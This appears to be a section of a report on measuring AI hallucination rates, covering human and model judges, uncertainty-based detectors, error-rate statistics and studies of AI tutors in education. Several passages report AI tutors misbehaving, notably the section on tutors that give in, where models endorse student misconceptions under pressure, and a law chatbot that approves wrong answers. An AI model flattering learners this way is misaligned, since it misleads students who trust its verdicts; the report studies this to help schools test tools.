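Three annotators in the study by Song and colleagues all agreed on 82% of 50 claims, and two of the three agreed on another 14%. The team used the majority label and marked a claim inconclusive when there was no majority. A school could use the same rule, or ask a history teacher to decide the disputed claims. Either way, it should keep the original labels, because frequent disagreement on one type of claim usually means the instructions are unclear or the reference works conflict.

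Judges can also agree because they have all missed the same error. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to judge a model's answers to questions about the scientists' own papers. The scientists first commented freely, then reviewed the answers again using a list of questions based on the team's scheme of 20 error types.

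All ten scientists noticed unprompted that the model had misinterpreted a paper. Only one noticed made-up citation details, such as false author names or page numbers, and only because the model had got that scientist's own name wrong. With the list, eight found such errors according to the paper's table, though only five are named in its text. Part of the improvement may come from reading the answers a second time, since no comparison group reread them without the list. Still, a list takes little effort to make. For a history tutor, it could include dates, names of laws, quotations, references and the order of events.

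The scheme also separates wrong answers from incomplete ones and from answers to a different question. One scientist asked how diffractive optics are made, and the model described their properties and uses instead. Most of what it wrote was true, so the answer would have scored well on a claim-by-claim check.

### Model judges and how well they agree with people

Human judging is slow, and in 2023 it cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography, with an average of 26 to 41 facts in each. So they also built an automatic judge, which finds relevant Wikipedia passages and uses a language model to check whether each fact is true. The best version of the judge for each system came within two percentage points of the human score.

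This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the best version differed from system to system. One judge was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT but by 9.9 for Perplexity. When ChatGPT was the judge, it was better at judging individual facts, but most of its mistakes were accepting facts that Wikipedia did not support. Another judge made more mistakes, but they largely cancelled out, so its overall score was closer to the human one. A judge can therefore get the overall rate right while pointing to the wrong claims, which doesn't help a school that wants to know what to correct.

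In *MonperrusBench*, the computer scientist Monperrus (2026) tested judges on facts about his own life, which he knows better than anyone else. He asked 29 models for his biography and marked the false statements himself. He then gave five models the biographies and a list of all the false facts he had found, and asked which of those facts appeared in each biography.

| Judge | Flagged errors that were real | Real errors that it flagged | False facts in its own biography of him |
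|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 34% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 57% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 88% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 92% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 88% | 4 |

The best judge of the five models was the only one that had made mistakes in the biography it wrote, so a model's accuracy as a writer is a poor guide to its accuracy as a judge. The test covers one person, and newer models have since replaced all five. It was also easier than most real judging because the models only had to match the text against a list. Monperrus points out that a judge working this way cannot find a false statement that is not on the list.

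GPT-4o-mini did much better in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), where it judged short answers to factual questions. Three volunteers judged 200 of the same answers. The model flagged 96% of the answers that the volunteers considered wrong, and they agreed with 74% of its flags. The team deliberately included many answers on which two automatic methods disagreed, so agreement on ordinary answers may be higher. But the volunteers were friends and acquaintances of the researchers, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model agrees with experts.

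Xu and colleagues reported the closest agreement. Their judge, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, matched the annotators' final label on 98 of 100 claims. The team checked 20 claims for each of its five labels so that the sample included enough of the rarer ones. After weighting the results by how common each label was, accuracy was 95.6%.

Both of the judge's mistakes were among the 40 checked claims it had marked as supported. That is only 5%, but the judge marked 89% of all claims as supported. If both claims were actually unsupported, the true share of unsupported claims would be about 15%, not 11%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 40 claims. A validation sample needs to include many answers that the judge passed, because when most answers pass, many of the missed errors will be among them.

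### Detectors that do not look anything up

Some detectors try to spot hallucinations without any evidence, from signs of uncertainty in the model itself. The best known is semantic entropy, developed by Farquhar and colleagues. The software asks the model the same question several times, usually ten, and groups the answers by meaning, so that "in 1833" and "the year was 1833" count as the same answer. It then calculates

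H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. Suppose a model is asked when Parliament barred young children from most textile mills. If six answers say 1833, three say 1844 and one says 1819, H is 0.90 (using natural logarithms). If all ten answers differ in meaning, H is 2.30, and if they all agree, it is 0. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

The method misses consistent errors, because H is also 0 when the model gives the same wrong answer ten times. If a tutoring tool has learned a popular myth, or always accepts the premise that there was a Canal Lamps Act, its wrong answers will look as reliable as its answers about well-known facts. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors and never claimed it would catch consistent ones.

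Consistency can even be a sign of error. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested a related method, which measures how much a model's internal activity varies over ten answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, the method had an AUC of 0.27, on a scale where guessing scores 0.50 and perfect detection scores 1. The paper attributes this worse-than-guessing result to "confident myths", on which the model's activity varies little.

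Kim and colleagues found a similar weakness when they re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The detectors flagged confident errors less often than answers in which the model expressed uncertainty. They performed worst on errors that persisted under every rewording.

Published scores for detectors are often too high. *The Illusion of Progress* attributes this partly to ROUGE, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. Many studies counted an answer as a hallucination if the overlap was below 0.3. A long, correct answer to a short question fails this test, so a detector could score well just by flagging long answers.

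When the team used GPT-4o-mini's verdicts instead, one detector's AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a 31% drop, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the new score instead of the old one. Semantic entropy fell less on the same questions, from 0.836 to 0.729. But measuring the average length of several answers worked almost as well, with average scores of 0.71 and 0.72 for the two small models tested, compared with 0.73 and 0.77 for semantic entropy. The team counted refusals as hallucinations, so these scores measure the detection of refusals as well as false statements.

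Hussain and Kantarcioglu found another cause when they compared 22 detectors on six sets of test questions. In four of the sets, the text given to the model already contained the answers that the detectors had to tell apart. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple comparison of wording scored 0.98 without using the model. Their own detector scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but only 0.62 when the model had to write its own answers. On RAGTruth, where experts had labelled answers based on retrieved documents, most detectors scored close to chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that all of them scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their table includes a 0.39 and a 0.78.

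### Detectors in specialist subjects

A detector that works on general text may fail in a specialist subject. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (September 2026), Chundru and Biswas trained a detector on 21,000 general examples from HaluEval. It scored 0.977 on other examples from the same set. They then tested it on biomedical claims, each paired with evidence from a research abstract, and compared it with three detectors that had been given some biomedical examples.

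| Underlying model | Training examples | AUC on biomedical claims |
|---|---|---|
| General (DeBERTa) | 21,000 general | 0.515 |
| General (DeBERTa) | 484 biomedical | 0.582 |
| General (DeBERTa) | 21,000 general, then 484 biomedical | 0.610 |
| Biomedical (PubMedBERT) | 484 biomedical | 0.808 |

The general detector scored 0.515, barely better than guessing. It marked nearly every biomedical claim as a hallucination and was right about only 35% of them. The best score, 0.808, came from a model trained on medical research papers before it was given any of the examples. With only 106 test claims, each score could be off by about 0.1, but the gap between the two is too large to be due to chance.

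Part of the fall may be due to HaluEval. When Chundru and Biswas hid the source text from their detector, its results on HaluEval's question-answering examples hardly changed. They suggest that the false answers were implausible enough to spot without the source. ChatGPT wrote those answers, so the detector may also have learned to recognize ChatGPT's phrasing, which would not help it judge claims from elsewhere.

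Detecting hallucinations looks no easier in law. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison, 19 of the 22 detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on the legal questions.

A theoretical paper, *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), suggests that labelled errors could help with this. In its mathematical model, detecting hallucinations is known to be very hard for a detector trained only on correct statements, but one also trained on labelled errors can succeed. A school or law firm can have experts label some wrong answers from its own tool, then use them to train a detector and to measure how often any automatic judge is wrong in its own subject.

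### Correcting the rate for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a model judge checks 300 answers from the history tutor and flags 24, or 8%. Some of those 24 will be false alarms, and some wrong answers will have passed. Two numbers describe how often each happens:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, here 0.80.
- **Specificity** is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, here 0.97.

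If the true error rate is r, the judge flags 0.80 of the wrong answers and 0.03 of the correct ones, so the flagged share is 0.80r + 0.03(1 − r). Setting this equal to 0.08 and solving for r gives

corrected rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.08 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) ≈ 6.5%

Medical researchers use the same correction for imperfect diagnostic tests. In this example, about 19 or 20 of the 300 answers are wrong. The judge flags about 16 of them and misses about 4. It also flags about 8 correct answers.

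When errors are rare, specificity matters most because there are many more correct answers that the judge could wrongly flag. If sensitivity were 0.70 instead of 0.80, the corrected rate would rise only to 7.5%. If specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.97, the rate would fall to 4.0%, and at 0.92 it would be zero, because false alarms alone would account for all 24 flags. The formula is useless for a judge that flags nearly everything, like the general detector on biomedical claims, because sensitivity near 1 and specificity near 0 make the formula's denominator close to zero.

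The assessor therefore has to measure specificity carefully, on answers from the same tool and subject. If experts confirm that 100 answers are correct and the judge flags 3 of them, specificity is 0.97, but the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 1% to 8.5%. At the upper end, all 24 flags could be false alarms. With 1,000 confirmed answers and 30 false alarms, the interval narrows to about 2% to 4%.

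For a small test, it is simpler to have an expert check all 24 flagged answers and a random sample of 92 of the 276 that passed. Suppose the expert finds 16 errors among the flagged answers and one in the sample. Because the sample is a third of the passed answers, that suggests about three errors among all of them, for a total of 19 out of 300, or 6.3%. This method doesn't need a separate estimate of specificity, but the estimate of missed errors is rough when it is based on a single error.

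### How many answers are enough

Even with a perfect judge, a different set of 300 questions would give a somewhat different result. For 24 flags out of 300, the 95% confidence interval for the flagged share runs from about 5.4% to 11.6%. Correcting both ends for the judge's errors gives a range of about 3% to 11% for the true error rate. Uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity and specificity widens the range further. This test can't show that the tool, at an estimated 6.5%, is better than a rival at 8%, though a school that sees only the estimate might think it does. To have a good chance of telling a 4% error rate from a 6% one, the assessor would need about 1,900 answers from each tool.

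A test that finds no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 1%, so 1% is the 95% upper limit. When a test finds no errors, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of answers.

| Answers tested, none wrong | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
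| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An assessor needs about 3,000 answers without an error to show that a tool is wrong less than once in a thousand answers. If one answer is wrong, the assessor needs about 4,700. These figures assume that the judge misses no errors. If the judge detects only 80% of errors, 300 answers without a detected error give an upper limit of about 1.25% on the error rate. The limit also applies only to questions like those in the test.

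### Claims from the same answer

Errors tend to cluster within an answer, so 300 sets of revision notes with ten claims each don't count as 3,000 independent claims. Min and colleagues found that facts late in a biography were wrong more often than facts near the start, for all three systems. Two likely reasons are that early errors lead to later ones and that biographies tend to open with the best-known facts.

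Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective number of claims = total claims / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of claims per answer, and ρ measures how strongly errors in the same answer are correlated, from 0 for independent claims to 1 for claims that are all right or all wrong. With ten claims per answer and a ρ of 0.2, 3,000 claims carry about as much information as 1,070 independent ones. If none is false, the upper limit on the claim-level error rate is about 0.3%, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 were independent. If ρ is 1, the 3,000 claims carry only as much information as 300 independent ones.

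An assessor who doesn't know ρ can find the margin of error by resampling whole answers. Software draws 300 answers at random from the 300 in the test, allowing repeats, and calculates the claim-level rate. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of these rates give the confidence interval. Because each answer's claims stay together, the interval allows for errors that cluster. This doesn't work if the test found no errors, since every resample would give a rate of zero. In that case it is safer to count answers instead of claims.

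### Asking the same question again

A model can answer a question correctly once and get the same question wrong the next time. If it gets a question wrong on one try in five, asking it once has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and asking it ten times lowers that chance to about 11%.

Repeating questions also shows what kind of errors a tool makes. A tutor with a 10% error rate could always get the same one in ten questions wrong, or it could get each question wrong one time in ten. In the first case, a pupil who asks again will get the same wrong answer and semantic entropy will not detect it, but the school can warn pupils about the topics concerned. In the second case, there is no topic to warn about, but asking twice will often expose the error.

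Varying the wording also helps. Kim and colleagues put each question to several models in up to 30 wordings to see whether any wording produced the right answer. About ten wordings were enough to sort most questions the same way as all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8).

Repeating questions can't replace asking more of them, because answers to the same question are related, as claims in the same answer are. Thirty questions asked ten times each give 300 answers but cover only 30 facts. With a limited budget, the school could ask all 300 questions once to estimate the rate, then ask 30 of them in ten different wordings to see how stable the answers are. If the tutor searches the web, its answers may also change as the pages do, so some of the repeats should be on different days. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, repeated its questions daily.

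## Education: how often tutoring tools err and what it does to learners

Tutoring tools explain a subject and tell pupils whether their work is right. Most tests of hallucination cover only the explanations. Incorrect feedback can do more damage, because a pupil who is told that her wrong answer is correct has no reason to check it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on AI feedback in statistics teaching, cites earlier research showing that such errors harm students because they are harder to detect.

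A model that answers most questions in a subject correctly can still make mistakes when it teaches. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2025), older ChatGPT models gave the right answer to 85.5% of algebra problems, but only 56.6% of their tutoring dialogues were entirely correct. Part of the gap is due to length, since one mistake anywhere in a dialogue keeps it from counting as entirely correct. Still, a school can't infer how well a tool tutors from the underlying model's test scores.

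### Mathematics hints and majority voting

The best-known early error rate comes from Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*. They gave ChatGPT 75 problems from algebra and statistics textbooks and used its worked solutions as hints. Six undergraduates checked the hints and rejected 24 on average, or 32%. Every rejected hint had both a wrong answer and wrong working. The study used the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, so the 32% is out of date, but its later results are still useful.

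The researchers had ChatGPT solve each problem ten times and kept the most common answer.

| Subject | Wrong, one solution | Wrong, most common of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 29% | 13% |

Voting works when the wrong answers are scattered. If a model answers ten times, five correct answers easily beat five different wrong ones, but a mistake made six times wins the vote. The weaker result in statistics suggests that ChatGPT more often repeated the same wrong answer there, a problem that also limits semantic entropy. But there were only 24 statistics problems, so 13% is about three problems, and chance may explain some of the gap. A school whose supplier relies on voting should ask for results in the subject it teaches.

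Pardos and Bhandari also measured learning, with 274 adults recruited online. Test scores rose by 17 percentage points among those who saw ChatGPT's hints, by 12 among those who saw hints by human tutors and by 2 among those who saw none. The difference between the two kinds of hint could be due to chance, and the ChatGPT group started with lower scores, which left it more room to improve. More importantly, the researchers had removed every wrong hint, so the result is evidence that correct AI hints help people learn but doesn't show what wrong ones do. Checking took about 38 seconds per hint, which is practical for a school with a fixed set of hints but not for a live chat.

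### A law tutor that praised wrong answers

In *GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All*, Alimardani and Jane (2025) tested a chatbot in live chats with students. They built the chatbot, SmartTest, on a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and used it in criminal law classes at the University of Wollongong in Australia. Its hidden instructions contained the questions, a guide to the correct answers, and a direction to steer students towards the answer with hints. The researchers ran five rounds in late 2023, then read the conversations and counted those with at least one fault.

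| Round | Type of question | Conversations | With a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short problem scenario | 39 | 17 (44%) |
| 2 | Longer problem scenario | 43 | 23 (53%) |
| 3 | Longer problem scenario | 38 | 15 (39%) |
| 4 | Several short questions | 26 | 7 (27%) |
| 5 | Several short questions, answers of a few words | 32 | 2 (6%) |

SmartTest seldom invented law, probably because the researchers had given it the law it needed. Its most worrying fault was approving wrong or incomplete answers. In one conversation, it praised a student's answer and then asked what reduction in sentence an offender gets for pleading guilty at least 14 days before the trial. The student typed "yay", apparently in response to the praise. SmartTest replied that this was absolutely correct and gave the real answer, 10%.

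Alimardani and Jane count that as a fault even though the student saw the right figure, because a student who reads "correct" may skip the rest. They also count confusing feedback and failures to correct a partial answer. A definition limited to false statements about the law would give lower rates.

The low rate in the last round is also uncertain, because two faults in 32 conversations are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 21%. Both faults were the same mistake, on a question with two correct answers, "rehabilitation" and "specific deterrence". SmartTest asked for something more precise if a student began with "deterrence", but accepted "deterrence" if it came after "rehabilitation". The researchers had tested many possible answers before the class, but had not tried that order.

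Two other papers also found that giving a model the correct answer doesn't guarantee that it will assess a student's work correctly. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models have trouble finding the mistake in a student's solution even when they can see the correct solution. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on a statistics mock exam taken by 70 students. The model made errors even though the instructors had given it the correct answers. Many were one-word slips or bad translations, but some were misleading explanations of statistical concepts, which a student could absorb without noticing.

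Newer models don't automatically remove the problem. Alimardani and Jane picked five conversations in which the original model had failed, replayed them to six models released in 2024 and early 2025, and scored the replies out of 5. On average, GPT-4o scored 2.0 points higher than the original model, but o1-mini scored 0.7 points lower even on these conversations. One model's score on the same conversation varied by 3.5 points over three attempts. Five conversations are too few to rank the models, all of which are now old.

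### Five errors in 3,617 messages

A trial by Google and Eedi, a mathematics platform that many British schools use, found a much lower error rate. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes the trial, in which LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, tutored pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools in May and June 2025. A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it before the pupil saw it. Reviewers found factual errors in five of the 3,617 drafts, or 0.14%.

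A pupil exchanges many messages with a tutor, so the rate per message understates what she meets over a term. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 messages is

1 − (1 − 0.00138)⁵⁰ ≈ 6.7%

Five errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.045% to 0.32% per message, so a student who receives 50 messages has between a 2.2% and a 15% chance of seeing at least one error. A class of thirty students receiving 50 messages each would see about two errors in 1,500 messages at the estimated rate, and nearly five at the upper limit.

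The true rate could be higher, because the team looked for errors only among the 926 drafts that tutors had changed and counted every approved draft as correct. If just one in 500 of the 2,691 approved drafts contained an error, the total number of errors would double. The tutors were qualified teachers and probably caught most mistakes, but they were also busy, and 82% of them chose the ability to support several students at once as LearnLM's most useful feature. Rechecking a random sample of approved drafts would have provided an estimate of the missed errors with little effort.

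Most of the five errors concerned the conversation rather than the mathematics. In one, LearnLM gave a pupil's answer as "Certain" when he had chosen "Impossible", and in another it called for three numbers when there were two. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3. LearnLM seldom had to work out the mathematics, since the platform supplied the question, the pupil's wrong answer, the right answer and an explanation of the likely misconception.

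The tutors corrected all five drafts before pupils saw them. Many schools would want to use LearnLM unsupervised, but no pupil in the trial did, so the learning results describe only supervised tutoring. After a session with LearnLM, pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a pre-written hint. The interval for LearnLM's lead over the human tutors runs from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points, so there may be no real difference between them.

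### Why these rates cannot be ranked

| Tool and date | Task | Unit | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5, December 2022 | Solve a textbook problem | One worked solution | Wrong answer or wrong working | 32% |
| SmartTest on GPT-4, late 2023 | Judge a law student's answers against a guide | One conversation | False, confusing or uncorrected | 6% to 53% |
| LearnLM, May and June 2025 | Help a pupil who has picked a known wrong option | One draft message | Factual error, in drafts that tutors changed | 0.14% |

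The error rates in this table fall from 32% to 0.14% over two and a half years. Models improved over that time, but every other column changes as well, so better models alone may not explain the drop.

The difference in units is the easiest to adjust for. The LearnLM trial included at least 467 supervised sessions, so its five errors affected at most about 1% of sessions. That is closer to the figure for SmartTest's best round than 0.14% is.

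The definition of an error matters more. About a third of the tutors' edits to LearnLM's drafts, roughly 310 messages, were meant to improve "factual or contextual clarity". In one, LearnLM asked a pupil what subtracting 0 from 20 meant in this context, and the tutor changed the question to how many students were in the class. LearnLM's question wasn't false, but Alimardani and Jane might have called it confusing. If they had counted even a tenth of these edits as faults, LearnLM's error rate would rise to about 1% of messages, seven times the published figure.

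The tasks also differ greatly in difficulty. A multiple-choice question in mathematics has one right option and a few wrong ones that a platform can explain in advance, whereas a law student can argue a case in many ways, some of which no answer guide covers. The LearnLM team says that its trial offers limited evidence about subjects such as history and literature. The 0.14% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to a history tutor, and SmartTest's longer questions are probably a better guide to where one will struggle.

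### Quiz questions and feedback on writing

Teachers also use AI to write quizzes. Wang and Katsaggelos (2026), in *Hallucination-Free Automatic Question & Answer Generation for Intuitive Learning*, list four ways in which a multiple-choice question can go wrong:

- The explanation does not support the answer marked as correct.
- The question has no valid answer, or more than one.
- The explanation contains a factual error.
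- The calculation or reasoning is faulty.

In their system, one AI agent writes a question, then others check it for these faults and send it back for revision. With a small, cheap model (GPT-4.1-nano), the error rate fell by about half after one round of checking and by more than 90% after seven.

The title overstates the paper's evidence. The paper gives neither the starting error rate nor the number of questions, and one of its two authors works for the company whose learning app the system serves. If 20% of questions were faulty at first, a 90% cut leaves 2%, and a quiz of 20 questions then has a 33% chance of containing at least one faulty question. If the starting rate was 50%, the chance is 64%. A wrong answer key is an especially unfair error because it penalises pupils who know the subject, and it affects everyone who takes the quiz. It is also one of the easiest errors to prevent,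 because a teacher can work through a quiz before the lesson, which isn't possible with a live conversation.

Feedback on language learning poses a different difficulty, since much of what makes it good or bad is not a matter of true and false. Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une explication*, describe six things that good feedback does:

- It identifies the error correctly.
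- It considers whether the language suits the occasion.
- It suggests why the learner made the error.
- It picks out what matters most.
- It shows how to improve.
- It helps learners to monitor their own work.

A learner who uses the wrong past tense may not know the verb's forms, or may have misunderstood when the action took place. If a tool corrects the verb but explains the wrong cause, the sentence will be correct but the explanation won't help the learner. A job application can also be grammatically correct but far too informal, and a tool that checks only grammar will miss the problem.

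Knight and colleagues give no error rates, so their list is more useful as a marking scheme than as evidence of how often tools fail. The list includes errors that a claim-by-claim check would miss, such as a wrong diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis is a false claim about what is going on in the learner's head, so a language teacher who knows the learner might be able to identify the error, but no one could do so from a reference work.

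Imperfect feedback can still be better than none. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a trial in which 459 secondary-school learners of English wrote and then revised argumentative essays. Those who received AI feedback improved their essays more than those who received none, by 0.19 standard deviations. This effect is small, and means that a typical learner with feedback did better than about 58% of those without it.

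### Tutors that give in

An AI tutor may correct a mistake and then retract the correction when the student objects. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested this with 252 common misconceptions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, economics and computer science. A simulated student stated the misconception, the model responded, and the student then pressed the model to agree. The study scored only the model's second reply, which failed if it endorsed the misconception or blurred the correction.

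| How the student presses | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses advanced jargon that doesn't apply at this level | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Says that notes or a teacher support the mistake | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asks not to be told that it's wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude each failed about 14% of the time overall, but in different situations. Failure rates also varied by subject. GPT-5.2 gave in to 29% of emotional appeals in economics, and Claude gave in 30% of the time when students used jargon in chemistry. The student's apparent confidence had little effect on GPT-5.2.

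The published rate is probably too low. Two models judged the replies, and the researchers decided the 530 cases on which the judges disagreed, ruling that the tutor had given in on 520 of them. One of the judges, GPT-5.2, had flagged none of its own failures. The researchers also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and reclassified ten as failures. If the same share of the other passes were wrong, the true rate would be about 23%, plus or minus five or six points.

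These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may resist pressure better. The conversations were artificial and all included pressure, so 14% does not measure how often ordinary tutoring goes wrong. But the situation is common in schools. A pupil whose revision notes mention the Canal Lamps Act will naturally reply "but it's in my notes" when a tutor tells her that there was no such Act. A test that stops after the tutor's first answer would record a success, even if the tutor gave in to that reply.

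Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge the argument that some softness is good teaching, since blunt correction can discourage a pupil and a tutor sometimes ought to follow the teacher's conventions. They count a warm or tentative reply as a failure only if it leaves the misconception uncorrected. Human readers can find that distinction hard to make, which is a reason to have teachers judge a sample of these replies instead of relying on a model.

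### What errors do to learners

Two experiments published in July 2025 tested directly what wrong answers do to learning, and at first sight they disagree.

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025), 177 college students and other adults studied introductory statistics with a chatbot, which the researchers had programmed to make specific factual errors for some of them. Participants also had an online textbook and a search engine. They could report problems using a button under each answer, and a correct report earned a small bonus. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Undetected errors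 also lowered learners' confidence in their own ability.

Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it, so 15% is a minimum detection rate. But practice scores fell by more than half, so noticing errors can't have protected many participants. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, though it is hard to explain a gap this wide by such differences.

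The drop of about 35 points applies only to problems on which the chatbot had misled people, so the average effect of using a tool that is occasionally wrong would be smaller. If a tutor misled learners on one topic in twenty, and each error had the same effect, average accuracy over all topics would fall by about 2 points. That loss would be easy to miss in an overall average, even though the pupils affected would do much worse on those topics.

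*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 252 learners and twelve mathematics problems. One group received no feedback, and the other three received AI feedback that was always correct, wrong half the time, or always wrong. The errors were real model hallucinations. Learners whose feedback was always correct and learners whose feedback was always wrong both improved significantly more than those who received none. The always-wrong group also spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion.

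The researchers suggest that people probably noticed something was wrong and worked harder as a result. Participants rated feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained. The summary contradicts itself on whether they found the feedback useful, so it can't support a conclusion about perceived usefulness. It reports that the group whose feedback was always wrong rated it as more useful than the other two groups rated theirs, but a few lines later it reports that usefulness ratings fell as errors increased.

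Several differences between the experiments may reconcile them:

The statistics learners did worse than people who used an error-free chatbot, while the mathematics learners did better than people who received no feedback. The same tool could produce both results, because a tutoring tool that makes errors may help less than an accurate one but more than no feedback, if it keeps the learner thinking about the problem.

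The statistics errors were plausible because they were specific false statements that fit the topic. A learner can sometimes spot a hallucinated solution to a mathematics problem, for example when one line doesn't follow from the one before or when the answer to an equation such as 5y + 3 = 10y − 4 fails on substitution. Learners have no such test for a false definition in statistics or a false date in history.

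Learners soon start to ignore or dispute feedback that is always wrong, but they get no such warning when only some of it is wrong. In the mathematics trial, every group that received feedback improved significantly more than the group that received none, except the group whose feedback was wrong half the time. With about 63 people in each group, this may be due to chance, but it should concern schools more than the trial's other results because no real product is wrong every time.

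**What else learners could rely on.** In the earlier hint experiment by Pardos and Bhandari, who also worked on the mathematics trial, the platform marked every answer right or wrong and showed the solution on request. If the mathematics trial worked the same way, learners had a reliable way to check the unreliable feedback. The statistics learners had a textbook and a search engine but had to decide to use them.

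Steinbach and colleagues found that learners who knew more mathematics were better at recognising wrong feedback, but found no sign that prior knowledge changed how much people learned from it. In the statistics experiment, the chatbot's errors did more harm to people who knew less about the subject. Tiffany Li, quoted in Stevens News, explains that many learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed. That habit works for someone revising a familiar topic, but a beginner has no prior beliefs to prompt a check.

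Other groups were also more vulnerable to the errors. People who had used chatbots less and people whose first language wasn't English reported fewer of them, and women's practice scores fell further than men's. The study doesn't establish why, and differences between subgroups in a sample of 177 are uncertain. Schools still have reason to look at results by group, since a tool that suits the average pupil could be setting others back.

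Li suggests that a chatbot may be a poor choice when students first meet a concept and a better one later, when they have learned the basics and are preparing for a test. This fits the evidence on detection, though none of these experiments compared early use with late use. Following her advice wouldn't have protected the pupil with the Canal Lamps Act in her notes, because she was already revising when she met that "fact" for the first time.

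### Shorter answers, constant doubt and students' own checks

In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, the same team (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to make a science and mathematics chatbot's errors easier to spot. When one version gave shorter answers, learners became better at detecting errors of logic but did not consult other resources more often. Learners can usually catch a false statement with no flaw in its reasoning only by looking it up, so shorter answers are unlikely to help much with wrong dates or invented laws.

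The other version expressed uncertainty in every answer. People adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effect on learning was mixed. When every answer sounds uncertain, learners can't tell which ones to doubt, and someone who stops trusting the chatbot may also stop using its correct explanations without replacing them. The researchers conclude that the warning has to be more credible and that designers need to keep learners working when those learners stop using the chatbot. A tutor that said "I'm not sure about this date, look it up in chapter 4" might do both, but only if it said so when its answer was likely to be wrong.

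In Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey of engineering students, the most common complaint was incorrect or nonexistent references, which made up nearly a quarter of the comments about what had gone wrong. Invented facts came next. Some students described a model that kept returning to the same failed solution. One described a model that reworked a problem to match the student's own wrong steps, the behaviour that Kasneci and Kasneci measured.

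Slightly more than half of their comments on how they recognise a hallucination described an impression: the answer seemed illogical, too general or too long, or came without sources. The rest described some form of checking. Of these, 70% involved an outside check, such as consulting lecture slides or running the code, and 30% involved asking the same model how confident it was or asking it the question again, which doesn't catch errors the model makes consistently.

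These students often asked about code, which they could test by running it, but two of them still said they couldn't identify hallucinations at all. Younger pupils asking about history have less knowledge to judge an answer by and can't test it by running it. The survey covers only the errors that students noticed, and it didn't test whether the methods they reported work. In the statistics experiment, people had similar resources and a financial reason to use them, but they still didn't report most errors.

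### What to measure in a school

A school assessing an AI history tutor can start with the error rate in the tutor's explanations, but it needs a separate test of how well the tutor judges pupils' answers. The school can collect 200 pupils' answers, 100 that a teacher has marked right and 100 marked wrong, and give them all to the tutor. It can then measure the share of wrong answers the tutor approves and the share of right answers the tutor rejects.

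Suppose a tutoring tool approves 8% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones. A strong pupil who gets one answer in ten wrong will receive a false verdict on 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.6% of her answers. A weaker pupil who gets eight in ten wrong will receive one on 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 2% = 6.8% of his. False approvals, the hardest errors to notice, are eight times as frequent for him (6.4% of answers against 0.8%), and he is also less likely to notice them. A single average for the class would hide these differences.

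The test answers should include partly correct ones, which SmartTest handled poorly, and ones that make the same points in a different order. The assessor should also dispute some of the tutor's correct verdicts, by citing a teacher or asking the tutor to be kind, and record how often the tutor changes its verdict.

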